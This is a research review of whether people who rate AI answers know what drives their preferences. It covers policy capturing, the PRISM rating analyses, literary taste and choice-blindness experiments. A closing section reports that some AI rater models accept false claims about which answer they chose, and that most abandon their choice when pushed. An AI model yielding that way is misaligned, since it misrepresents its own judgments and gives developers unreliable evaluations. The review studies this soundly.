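Stated weights did reveal some conflicts between doctors. Eighteen doctors said they were less likely to prescribe the cholesterol drug to smokers, and 11 said they were more likely to. In their judgments, smoking had a detectable negative effect for 11 doctors and a detectable positive one for three.

The rank order of the doctors' stated weights matched that of their captured weights only moderately, with average rank correlations of 0.59 for the cholesterol task and 0.64 for the migraine task. The match should have been closer if the doctors knew which cues mattered most but could not put numbers on them. However, this is a harsh test, because small random errors can easily reorder the many cues with weights near zero.

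In a second study by Harries, doctors saw only the information they chose to reveal about each patient. The weights they said they gave each cue were closer to how often they looked at it than to how much it affected their decisions. Harries concluded that the doctors knew what they had paid attention to, and that their ideas about good practice had guided that attention.

Raters could make this mistake in good faith. Someone who checks every factual claim in an AI answer will remember spending most of their effort on accuracy. But if both answers are usually accurate, the checking rarely decides the choice, and tone or length may decide it instead.

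### Evidence for partial access

In an experiment that Reilly and Doherty published in 1989, forty students assessed jobs described by 19 cues and rated the importance of the cues before and after the task. According to Harries, the earlier ratings correlated with the captured weights at 0.20 on average, and the later ones at 0.44. The students had learned something about their policies by making the judgments, though they may have done so by remembering their choices rather than by observing their thinking. This result seems to conflict with Nisbett and Wilson's argument, which implies that people should know no more about their policies after using them than before.

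In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, students recognised their own captured policies far more often than chance, which Reilly and Doherty (1992) also took as a sign of self-insight. But recognition depends on how distinctive each policy is, so the result is hard to turn into an estimate of how much people know about their own policies.

In the 1992 experiment, students also stated weights for assessing possible roommates. The average correlation between these and their captured weights rose from about 0.4 with six uncorrelated cues to about 0.7 with 12 cues that were correlated as they would be in real life. Harries suggests the correlation rose because the longer list contained more cues that students ignored and could easily report ignoring. If so, adding irrelevant items to a questionnaire can raise the correlation even if people know no more about the cues they use.

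Unfamiliar tasks reduce the influence of textbook theories, because participants have to learn what the cues mean. In three such experiments, published by Lagnado, Newell, Kahan and Shanks in 2006, participants learned to predict an outcome from four imperfectly reliable cues. They could then accurately report how the cues related to the outcome and how they had used them.

Other learning experiments suggest that people are only partly aware of what drives their judgments. Participants learned which cues were relevant from feedback with 25% added noise, then made judgments without feedback and rated the relevance of each cue. Their judgments seemed to reflect both beliefs they could state and things they had learned but couldn't state. On the more complex tasks, they learned little that they could state, but their explicit beliefs still influenced their judgments and made those judgments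 less accurate. Such people can report their beliefs correctly and still miss part of what drives their judgments, which would produce the moderate correlations found in experts.

### One hundred choices between homes and films

The most favourable results come from Morris and colleagues. They recruited online samples that were representative of the United States in age, race and gender, whereas most earlier studies of such choices had used small samples of undergraduates.

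Each of the 100 choices showed participants a table describing two options on nine attributes. In two studies the options were hypothetical homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The first study used the same choices for everyone, and the second generated new ones for each person. In a third study the options were real films, described by qualities such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. Before each choice there was a seven-second wait, so that participants would not click through without reading.

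Afterwards, participants reported which attributes they had considered, how much they had cared about each, which one had mattered most, and the direction of each preference. The researchers fitted six rules to each person's choices. One was a full weighted sum, and the others used simplifications such as relying on one attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute considered, or counting only which option was better on each attribute. Participants read descriptions of these simplifications and said which ones they had used.

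| | Homes, same choices for all | Homes, different choices | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of stated and captured weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's top three attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Participants who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

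Guessing would have identified the method correctly about 17% of the time. So people knew a good deal about how they had combined the attributes, but much more about which attributes had mattered.

These results surprised specialists. The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation between stated and captured weights. The average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty had the lowest average, 0.32. The scientists' predictions about method were much better, averaging 36%.

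Morris and colleagues compared participants from the first home study and the film study with paid observers. Each observer saw all 100 of a participant's choices, clicked on the same options, and then reported the weights and method they thought the participant had used. The observers earned more money for more accurate answers, an incentive the participants didn't have. Even so, the observers' average correlations with the captured weights were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the participants'.

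Participants could therefore have reached much of the 0.80 for homes without private self-knowledge. Most people want a bigger home and less traffic, and observers can see when someone always picks the larger home. The difference in accuracy between participants and observers is better evidence of self-insight than the 0.80 itself. It also meets Nisbett and Wilson's earlier standard, that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

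The source of the advantage is less clear. Participants may have noticed how they were choosing, or already known things about themselves that observers did not, such as a strong dislike of small homes. Morris and colleagues think such prior knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they watched.

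Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. The researchers could not reliably predict a person's accuracy from questionnaires about self-reflection, tests of attention and reasoning, or experience with the type of choice. Some of the variation must be noise, but on this evidence, a developer could not select trustworthy raters by asking them how well they understand themselves.

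### How far do these results carry over to AI answers?

The home and film studies made self-insight easier in several ways. The tables named every attribute and gave its value, so participants did not have to notice or infer the attributes themselves. Morris and colleagues say that people may well be less aware of attributes that are presented less explicitly. A rater who reads two AI answers sees only text and has to judge how accurate or clear each answer is. The rater may also respond to an answer's length or formatting without thinking of these as attributes.

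The attributes, such as the size of a home, were also respectable reasons for a choice. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people should report accurately when the real influences are plausible and easy to bring to mind, and when there are few other plausible candidates. The high correlations therefore don't contradict the stockings experiment, where nobody would accept the real influence as a reason.

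Participants also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. The study had no comparison group without this instruction, so its effect is unknown. A developer could easily give raters the same instruction and test whether their reports improve.

Excluding people who used a single attribute lowered the averages for the home studies only slightly, so those people do not explain most of the result. But a task that leads around half the participants to rely on one attribute may also encourage the others to use simple policies. In the film study, only 15% of people relied on one attribute, and self-insight was lowest. The film study is probably the better guide to AI answers, because its attributes were qualities such as good dialogue, which cannot vary independently in real films. Correlated attributes would make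 the captured weights less precise, so the figure of 0.57 may understate what people knew.

The researchers excluded about a fifth of the people they recruited, for reasons such as failing comprehension questions, admitting inattention or giving contradictory directions for their preferences. Commercial raters may be less attentive than the people who remained, and may also have reason to give the answer their employer's guidelines favour.

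Perhaps the most important difference is the number of choices. After 100 choices between well-varied options, a regression can estimate a person's weights without asking them. Stated weights would be more valuable for someone who has made only 10 or 20 choices, but Morris and colleagues did not test how accurate they are that early. The improvement from 0.20 to 0.44 in the job-assessment experiment suggests that people need some experience of the task before they can describe their policy. It also suggests that importance ratings collected before raters see any answers are a poor substitute for ratings collected afterwards. Even accurate general weights would not guarantee a correct explanation of a single choice, since people sometimes explain a choice they never made.

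Raters should be best at identifying what drives their judgments when they have judged many answers that differ visibly on a few named qualities, and when they report soon afterwards how much each quality counted. They should be worse at it when the qualities are hard to separate, or when training has taught them what they ought to value. Nisbett and Wilson say people tend to overlook the influence of the order in which they saw things, contrasts with whatever came just before, and the absence of something. For example, a rater might prefer an answer because it leaves out a needless warning, but credit its clarity.

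How much a developer can trust a rater's report also depends on what the report is about. Harries's doctors were usually right when they called a cue unimportant and often wrong when they called it important. But the cues were respectable medical reasons, which the doctors had no motive to deny using. The stockings shoppers were just as sure that position had not affected them, and they were wrong. A developer can probably believe a rater who says that creativity made little difference, but a rater's denial that the order of the answers mattered is very weak evidence.

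## Do people who rate AI answers reward what they say they value?

Chen and colleagues compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they valued with how they rated 29,347 answers. The match depended on how the researchers measured each quality. Participants who said a quality mattered to them tended to favour models that other participants had found strong on it. But when the researchers computed the quality from the text of the answers, these participants gave it no more weight than anyone else did. Answer length had the largest weight of any cue, and the survey did not ask about it.

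### Comparing answers to the same prompt

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts and used the rating slider in their own ways, so one person's 70 is hard to compare with another's. Chen and colleagues therefore compared answers only within a conversation, where the prompt and the rater were the same. Scores still varied widely within conversations, with a median gap of 52 points between the best and worst answers on a 100-point scale.

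The main regression is

s_icj = α_c + Σ_k β_k x_cjk + μ_m + π_p + e_icj

Here s_icj is participant i's rating of answer j in conversation c, x_cjk is the answer's value on cue k, and β_k is that cue's weight. The term α_c accounts for whatever the answers in a conversation share, such as the topic and how generous the rater is. The term μ_m accounts for the general popularity of the model that wrote the answer, and π_p accounts for the answer's position on the screen. A cue therefore gets a positive weight only if answers with more of it scored higher than other answers to the same prompt, after allowing for model, position and the other cues.

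The researchers computed 12 cues from the text and designed seven to match the wording of the survey. For example, they counted numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative", and measured how similar the answer was to the prompt for "helpful and relevant". The other five covered things the survey had not asked about.

### What the ratings rewarded

The weights are in rating points for a difference of one standard deviation within a conversation.

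| Cue | Surveyed quality it stood for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | 5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | 1.93 |
| Freedom from defects such as cut-off sentences | Fluency | 1.58 |
| Similarity to the participant's self-description | Values | 0.83 |
| Phrases that mark different viewpoints | Diversity | 0.65 |
| Positive sentiment | None | 0.19 |
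| Praise or validation of the user | None | 0.09 |
| Phrases that urge caution | Safety | 0.05 |
| Varied vocabulary | Creativity | −0.07 |
| Numbers and capitalised words | Factuality | −0.51 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |

The five cues missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings within conversations as the seven meant to match the survey. Model and position alone explained 19.5% of this variation. Adding the seven matching cues raised this to 22.6%, and adding the other five instead raised it to 23.1%. Adding all 12 raised it to 25.6%, leaving about three quarters unexplained.

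Length had the largest weight even though Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep their answers to about 50 words, partly to stop length from affecting the ratings. The median answer was 57 words long. The result therefore concerns fairly small differences between short answers and is weak evidence about whether people would prefer 600 words to 300.

Length also mattered in later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, though its weight fell to 1.84. Other experiments also found that people favor longer answers. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 106 American participants rated longer answers higher whether they read them or listened to them, and the effect was stronger for reading.

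Part of the length weight may not be bias, because a longer answer can contain more useful material, which none of the 12 cues measures directly. PRISM participants perceived longer answers as more informative and as covering more viewpoints. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to separate length from quality. In its original comparisons, the better output was also longer 99.3% of the time, so the researchers generated new outputs that were longer than the excellent ones and asked the same people to judge again. They still could not separate the two, because rewriting an output to a target length may also change its quality.

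### Three measures of the same quality

To test the stated priorities, Chen and colleagues first made them relative by subtracting each participant's average importance rating from that person's seven ratings and dividing by the standard deviation. Someone who put every slider above 80 still has a highest and a lowest priority on this scale. They then estimated γ, the strength of the link between people's priority for a quality and the weight they give it. If γ is 1, a participant whose priority for a quality is one standard deviation higher gives it one more rating point of weight.

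In the planned test with the seven text measures, the average γ was 0.09 (standard error 0.08), so there was no clear link between what participants said they valued and what they rewarded. Helpfulness was a partial exception. Participants who rated it as more important gave more weight to similarity to the prompt, but this result survived correction for multiple tests only with the original importance ratings, not the relative ones.

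Only two of the seven text measures, those for fluency and diversity, clearly tracked how participants perceived the quality being measured. The count of numbers and capitalised words, used to measure factuality, was almost unrelated to whether readers found an answer factual, so raters who cared about facts had no reason to reward a high count.

Chen and colleagues therefore also tested two other measures. One combined all 12 cues, and the other, a model profile, used other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the answer. They built both from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half. They also removed the part of each rater's perceptions that the rater's own priorities could predict, in case people who care about factuality see more of it everywhere.

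| Measure of the quality | Average γ, tested alone | Average γ, all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Text measure | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Combined measure | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Model profile | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The gap between model profiles and text measures was clear and appeared in all 50 random splits the researchers tried. The combined measure fell between the two, but its differences from them could be due to chance.

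The match was strongest for helpfulness (1.50) and fluency (1.43), and there was no clear match for creativity (0.31) or values (0.17). This makes disagreement harder to explain, because creativity and values are among the qualities on which participants' stated priorities differed most. The figure for values may be low because an answer that reflects one person's values may conflict with another's, so other people's average perception of a model is a bad guide to whether it will suit a particular rater.

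### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Some participants complained about the length of the answers in their written feedback, and Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect these complaints. The rules detected requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer or more detailed ones from 24%. An independent coder checked a sample and found that about three quarters of the detected requests were real, but that the rules had detected only about a fifth of all requests.

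Participants' requests for shorter or longer answers tracked their ratings, even when measured crudely. For each participant, the researchers took the share of their other conversations with a request for shorter answers and subtracted the share with a request for longer ones. A participant who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure gave length 0.78 points less weight. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would be roughly indifferent to length, though hardly anyone was that consistent. The link held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, so it does not depend on people justifying ratings they had already given.

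Raters' requests showed no detectable link with the weight they gave to length in the same conversation. Perhaps people ask for more detail when all four answers are thin, in which case the request would have little to do with how they ranked the four.

Adding raters' relative priorities across the seven surveyed qualities to their requests did not detectably improve predictions of the length weight. This is encouraging for developers who could ask raters how long they like answers to be. But nobody has tested that question on these participants, and a complaint about answers someone has just read may be more informative than a preference stated in advance.

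### Reasons and perceptions

The reasons participants gave for choosing their favourite answer were only weakly associated with measured properties of the text. On a standardised scale, a reason's association was 0.031 with the matching text measure and 0.045 with length, but 0.55 with the participant's own perception of the same quality.

The reasons were also specific. For example, people who said they chose an answer "because it was creative" had usually rated it as creative in particular, not just as good overall. The link between ratings and reasons was weakest for safety, which makes sense because an answer can be safe without anyone choosing it for that reason.

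We can't conclude from the 0.55 that the reasons are accurate. Participants scored their perceptions and their reasons together, after the conversation ended, for the same answer and in nearly the same wording. Someone who has just given an answer 90 for being well-written may well give a similar score to "I chose this response because it was well-written", whatever decided the choice. The tiny associations with the text don't show that the reasons are wrong either, because most of the text measures barely captured the qualities they stood for.

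### Why six conversations reveal so little about one person

Participants did seem to differ in lasting ways. Chen and colleagues fitted a model that splits each person's weight on a cue into a stable part and a part that changes between conversations. After correction for multiple tests, five of the 12 cues showed clear stable differences between people, and length showed the largest. Measured in standard deviations of a person's ratings, the average length weight was 0.23, and the stable part varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants would favour the shorter of two otherwise equal answers.

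But those people are hard to identify. The researchers split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights separately in each. Across cues, the average correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.02. This doesn't show that people have no stable weights, because the correlation for length was also low in simulated data with stable differences. It was 0.044 when those differences were the size the researchers had estimated, and only 0.133 when they were doubled.

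Each half contains about three conversations and 10 or 11 ratings, and a person's weight on length also changes from one conversation to the next by about as much as it differs between people. The estimates are therefore mostly noise. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much more data would help:

reliability with n halves = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

where r is the correlation between two halves. With r at 0.044, all six conversations together give a reliability of about 0.08. Reaching 0.5 would take about 22 halves, or more than 60 conversations. By the attenuation formula, people who could report their length weight perfectly would still show a correlation of only about 0.29 with the weight captured from six conversations.

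Raters' own inconsistency adds to the noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person scored an identical answer to an identical prompt 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers searched specifically for gaps of at least 15 points, so the list does not show how common such gaps are.

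The evidence for stable differences depends on the statistical model. When Chen and colleagues used a method with fewer assumptions, the interval for length was wide and included zero. On balance, stable differences seem likely to me given the simulations, but their size is uncertain.

### Does knowing the person help to predict their choices?

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict how participants would rank answers in conversations held out from training. A pooled model that used the text cues, the identity of the AI model and the screen position put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. They added one kind of personal information at a time, and the table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

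| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add stated priorities, linked to text cues | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add stated priorities, linked to model profiles | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Add reasons from other conversations | −0.17 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
| Add written requests from other conversations | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Add the person's own captured weights | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
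| Add the person's liking for particular AI models | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Use a better pooled model, with no personal information | 1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Using the best personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in every 770. The better pooled model got one more pair right in every 90. It used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and so can give length more weight in some situations than in others. About a third of its gain came from training on pairs of answers instead of separate ratings.

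Personal information can lower accuracy because the model has to estimate how each piece changes the weights, and noisy estimates put some close pairs in the wrong order. A participant's own captured weights slightly improved predictions of the scores, but not predictions of which answer would score higher.

These results show how much the tested methods could extract from about six conversations, but they don't show how much a longer history could add. Chen and colleagues saw no clear improvement as the number of earlier conversations grew, but few participants had more than five, so the test had little chance of detecting one.

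### Four explanations for the weak match

Participants knew something about their own preferences, so poor self-insight can't fully explain the mismatch between their stated priorities and their ratings. If people didn't know what they reward, the mismatch should persist however well researchers measure each quality. But priorities matched ratings once the measure came from people's perceptions, and complaints about length tracked the weight on length. PRISM can't show how much participants knew, because a proper test needs reliable weights for each person, such as those that Morris and colleagues captured from 100 choices.

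Poor measurement better explains the zero result for text measures. Most of those measures were only weakly related to the perceptions they were meant to capture, so they could not reliably show whether raters rewarded those qualities. However, model profiles differ from text measures in more than one way, which complicates this explanation.

The model profiles may have matched stated priorities better because they were more reliable, rather than because people think in terms of perceived qualities. Each profile averages the perceptions of many people, which removes much of the noise, while the combined measure predicted new participants' perceptions very weakly, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.12. Models that scored well on one quality also tended to score well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.92, so an apparent preference for factual models could be a preference for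 models that seem good overall.

Chen and colleagues checked this match in two ways. When they paired each priority with the profile for a different quality, the average γ fell from 0.93 to −0.06. When they removed the general quality that the profiles shared, a smaller but clear link of 0.29 remained, so general quality can't explain the whole match. But participants had scored these perceptions only for the answers they liked best. Each profile therefore reflects only a model's most successful answers, and neither check corrects for that selection.

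Raters also gave length more weight when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, and they penalised refusals less in controversial conversations. A single importance rating cannot reflect these shifts with context, even if it is accurate on average. But the stable differences in length weights barely changed after controlling for conversation type and prompt length. People's general wishes do not seem to change quickly either. When Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) contacted participants two years later for *PRISM-X*, 92% agreed that their original written description still fitted.

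Poor text measures probably account for most of the gap between what raters say they value and what they reward, and context limits how much even accurate priorities could explain. An experiment could separate these explanations more cleanly. Chen and colleagues suggest deliberately varying both the qualities and the cues, asking people about the same dimensions beforehand, and collecting many more judgments from each person.

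The answers came from late-2023 models, and a length cap cut off 12.9% of the answers mid-sentence. Ratings of current models would probably depend less on such defects. The participants were crowdworkers in short sessions, who may want different things from people using an assistant for their own work. The researchers planned the tests of text measures and reasons in advance, with the model profiles as a secondary check, but added the analyses of written requests and stable differences later.

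### A similar test with fiction

The closest comparison, *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), has far more choices per person. Sixty readers answered questions about their reading habits, favourite genres and reasons for reading, and rated the importance of 12 qualities such as "original style" and "rich characters". Each reader then chose between the texts in 100 pairs. The texts were 150-word extracts from old and modern fiction, poetry and online stories, and some passages written by AI models. Three readers judged each of the 2,000 pairs.

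The readers agreed with each other not much more than chance would predict, with an average kappa of only 0.14. If both texts are equally popular overall, two readers chose the same one about 57% of the time.

Chung and colleagues trained a separate model on 90 of each reader's choices and tested it on the other 10. The best type of model predicted 75.8% of the test choices correctly. A model trained on majority votes predicted the majority's choice 67.7% of the time. The researchers also used survey answers and demographics to predict each reader's weights. The resulting accuracy was 62.4% for readers whose other choices were in the training data and 63.4% for new readers. They concluded that stated preferences were of limited use.

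Some of the 75.8% is probably luck, which makes the comparison less clear. The researchers measured accuracy on the test pairs after each of 10 rounds of training and reported the best result. If they picked the best round separately for each set of 10 test pairs, random guesses made anew each round would score about 74%. A real model's predictions change much less between rounds, so the inflation would be smaller. A simpler personal model, whose result wasn't selected this way, reached only 62.4%, the same as the model that used survey answers.

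That doesn't show that the survey helped, because the model that used it had also learned what readers in general like. Chung and colleagues did not report results for the same model without the survey answers. A rough calculation from the agreement between readers suggests that a model that predicts the majority's preference 67.7% of the time would predict a single reader's preference about 60% of the time, without any information about that reader. The survey may therefore have improved accuracy by a couple of percentage points or not at all.

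Some evidence suggested that readers' choices were related to their stated tastes. When the researchers grouped readers by their choices, one group favoured suspense, and all nine of its members had said they enjoyed crime, mystery or thrillers. But the researchers looked for such patterns after forming the groups, and many of the answers that members shared were also common in other groups.

The survey also asked about qualities the task could barely show. A reader who loves gripping plots and rich characters has little chance to act on that when choosing between two 150-word extracts. Fiction may also be an especially hard case for stated preferences. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained directly on people's judgments with models limited to criteria that can be put into words. The gap between the two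 was largest for creative writing and peer review. The study covers only shared tastes, so it cannot show whether a reader's personal taste is any easier to describe.

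## Can a reason written after a choice explain that choice?

Policy capturing can show that a rater generally rewards accuracy, but not that accuracy decided a particular choice. To test the reason for a single choice, psychologists have let someone choose between two options, secretly swapped the chosen option for the rejected one, and asked the person to explain the choice. Most people miss the swap and give reasons for a choice they didn't make, a result known as choice blindness. This doesn't show that the reasons people give for their real choices are false.

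### Swapped faces

In the first full experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. After six of these choices, the experimenter handed over a photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. In three of those six cases, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% including those they identified afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked quite different. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would have spotted such a swap.

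Some participants must have invented their explanations, because they cited something only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Other explanations fitted only the original face, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Many were too general to match to either face.

Judges who did not know which choices had been swapped rated explanations of swapped and real choices as equally detailed, emotional and certain. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 of real ones more closely, using more than 30 measures of wording and a statistical analysis of meaning. No difference remained after correction for the number of comparisons, although the same methods found clear differences between men's and women's explanations.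 A developer therefore can't identify the trustworthy reasons in a preference dataset by looking for detailed or confident ones.

Johansson and colleagues call their method "neutral" on whether people also invent their reasons for real choices. A swap gives people false information about what they chose, so if they trust it and infer what they must have liked, they will get the wrong answer. After an ordinary choice, the same inference starts from the right option and may well reach the right answer. People who remember their reason will also describe the option they chose, so an ordinary explanation looks the same whether it was remembered or inferred.

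Moore and Haggard objected that the choice of a face hardly matters to anyone. In reply, the team described a supermarket experiment in which shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, then explained their choice while sampling what they thought was the winner again. When the experimenters had switched the samples, shoppers noticed no more than a third of the time. Even with pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, they noticed less than half the time. These choices don't matter much either, but a crowdworker who compares AI answers usually has just as little at stake.

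### Swapped AI answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran the experiment with AI answers. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. After half of the choices, participants had to justify their choice on a new page that showed only the chosen answer. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

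AI raters then sorted the justifications by the answer they described, and Wu reports that all of their classifications were checked manually.

| Justification | Share of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the answer the participant chose | 34.5% | Praise for extra detail about Columbus's aims, which only the chosen answer gave |
| Fits the swapped answer | 21.0% | Praise for a clear list of steps, which only the swapped answer had |
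| Generic | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |
| Objects to the swap | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |

In one case, the prompt asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer about how people came to associate the planet Venus with the Devil. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and ranked its brightness behind only the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate" and cited the claim about brightness, which was not in the answer they had chosen.

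Clear inventions like this one make up 21% of the cases, far less than the headline figure of 91%. More often, participants described the answer they had chosen while the page displayed the other one. They may have written from memory without rereading the page, in which case missing the swap is no evidence against their reason. However, remembering what an answer contained doesn't prove that this content decided the choice.

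Wu counted a swap as detected only if the justification mentioned it, so the count may also miss participants who noticed a swap and kept quiet. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a later questionnaire. Including those who did object, 40% of participants showed some awareness. Even if they had all noticed every swap they were given, 60% of the swaps would still have gone unnoticed.

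Many of the choices were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time and chance would be 50%. Someone who barely prefers one answer has little reason to remember which one it was, and "it gives clear information" could honestly describe either answer. Wu did not test whether people caught more swaps when they had a strong preference. The experiment is therefore least informative about the disagreements that matter most to developers, in which raters on both sides feel strongly.

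The page also made swaps hard to notice because it showed only one answer, without an A or B label. Many rating tools keep both answers on screen, which would make a swap easier to notice. But the reasons wouldn't necessarily be more truthful, since a rater could still compare the answers again and write down whatever difference stood out.

The sample was small, and all 18 objections came from 11 people. Wu's 95% interval for the undetected share, 86% to 94%, is probably too narrow because it treats four swaps seen by the same person as independent. The sorting of justifications also lacks a baseline. Two answers to the same prompt often overlap, and Wu did not report how often a justification for an ordinary choice seems to describe the rejected answer.

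The choice-blindness swaps cast doubt only on participants' explanations, because participants had already recorded their choices when the page misled them. Wu nevertheless sees choice blindness as a threat to the preference labels themselves, and trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels to show how much damage wrong labels could do. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers in the smaller of two models, while the larger one took about 33%. Accuracy on new pairs is a poor warning sign, because reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

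### Asking before the answer reappears

People may notice more swaps if they describe their choice before they see the option again. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 students. For some choices, they returned the photograph face down and interviewed the student about how the choice had gone. The interviewer asked questions such as what the student had looked at first and what happened next, but never asked why. After these interviews, students detected 80% of the swaps, either when they turned the photograph over or in questioning at the end of the experiment, compared with 33% after the usual question.

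The interviews took 17 to 45 minutes, for choices that had taken about three seconds. Such long questioning could help students remember their real reasons, but it could also help them build up a detailed story. The interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped and might have hinted at it, although the researchers checked that the questions suggested nothing about the faces beyond what the student had already said. A student could also catch a swap just by remembering the face, without knowing why it had appealed.

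Developers could adopt the easiest part of this method by hiding both answers before asking for a reason. Raters would then have to recall their reason instead of finding one in the text. They would probably forget some details, so the tool could show the answers again afterwards and let raters add to their reason, saving the original and expanded versions separately. Warning raters to be careful is unlikely to be enough, since Vogel, in a thesis at Lund University, found that people miss false feedback about their choices even when told to look for it.

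### Does giving reasons change the choice?

Asking people for reasons before they choose would prevent them from inventing reasons to fit the choice, but it could change what they choose. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students evaluated strawberry jams. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert ratings than those who did not. A second study in the paper, with 243 students choosing college courses, had a similar result.

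Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* that a person can disagree with experts about jam without making a mistake, so they tested whether people were happy with their own choices. They showed 43 students five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three of humorous pictures, mostly of cats. About half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then chose a poster to take home. Twenty of the 21 students who had not given reasons chose a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. When the researchers phoned about three and a half weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the others.

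Wilson and colleagues think that people who look for reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words and temporarily give them too much weight, then regret the choice when they return to their usual way of judging. In an earlier study by the same group, giving reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of those who knew a lot.

I would not put much weight on the size of these effects. The poster experiment was small, and all its participants were women at one university. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel re-enact the jam study in a teaching video, where the average correlation with the experts was nearly 0.6 when participants gave no reasons and below 0.2 when they did, but this was a classroom demonstration and not a proper replication.

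Accuracy, length and structure are probably the easiest qualities to name in an AI answer, while tone is harder to describe. Asking raters for reasons before they choose could therefore make them care more about accuracy and less about tone. That would help a developer who wants raters to catch factual errors, but it would distort the data for one who wants to learn which answers people enjoy. HelpSteer2's raters scored five criteria before they chose, so those criteria may have influenced their choices. PRISM's participants rated the answers before giving reasons.

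Even when raters give reasons after choosing, those who expect to be asked may pick the answer that is easier to defend. A developer could measure both effects by randomly assigning raters to explain before choosing, after choosing or not at all, and comparing the weights captured from each group's choices. Until someone does this, the safer default is to record the choice first and ask for reasons on a random minority of pairs, without telling raters in advance which ones.

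### Are AI raters' reasons any better?

Wu also tested fifteen AI models as raters. Each model compared two answers and explained its choice, and Wu then replied as if the model had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. But the models could check the claim against their own first reply, which a person in the face experiment could not do. When the first reply contained only the choice and no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Removing the reasons made only four models significantly worse, and six still caught nearly every false claim.

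Open pressure was much more effective. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. Developers who ask an AI rater why it made a choice should therefore avoid hinting at their own view.

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) is a better test of AI raters' reasons. Twelve models each repeatedly picked one of five fictional hotels and gave a reason. The researchers randomised the hotels' features and their order in the list to measure how much each one affected the choice, then compared these effects with how often the model mentioned each feature. The rank correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across models. Harries's doctors averaged about 0.6 on a similar measure, but they rated the importance of each cue, whereas a model can mention a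 feature often without claiming that it matters much.

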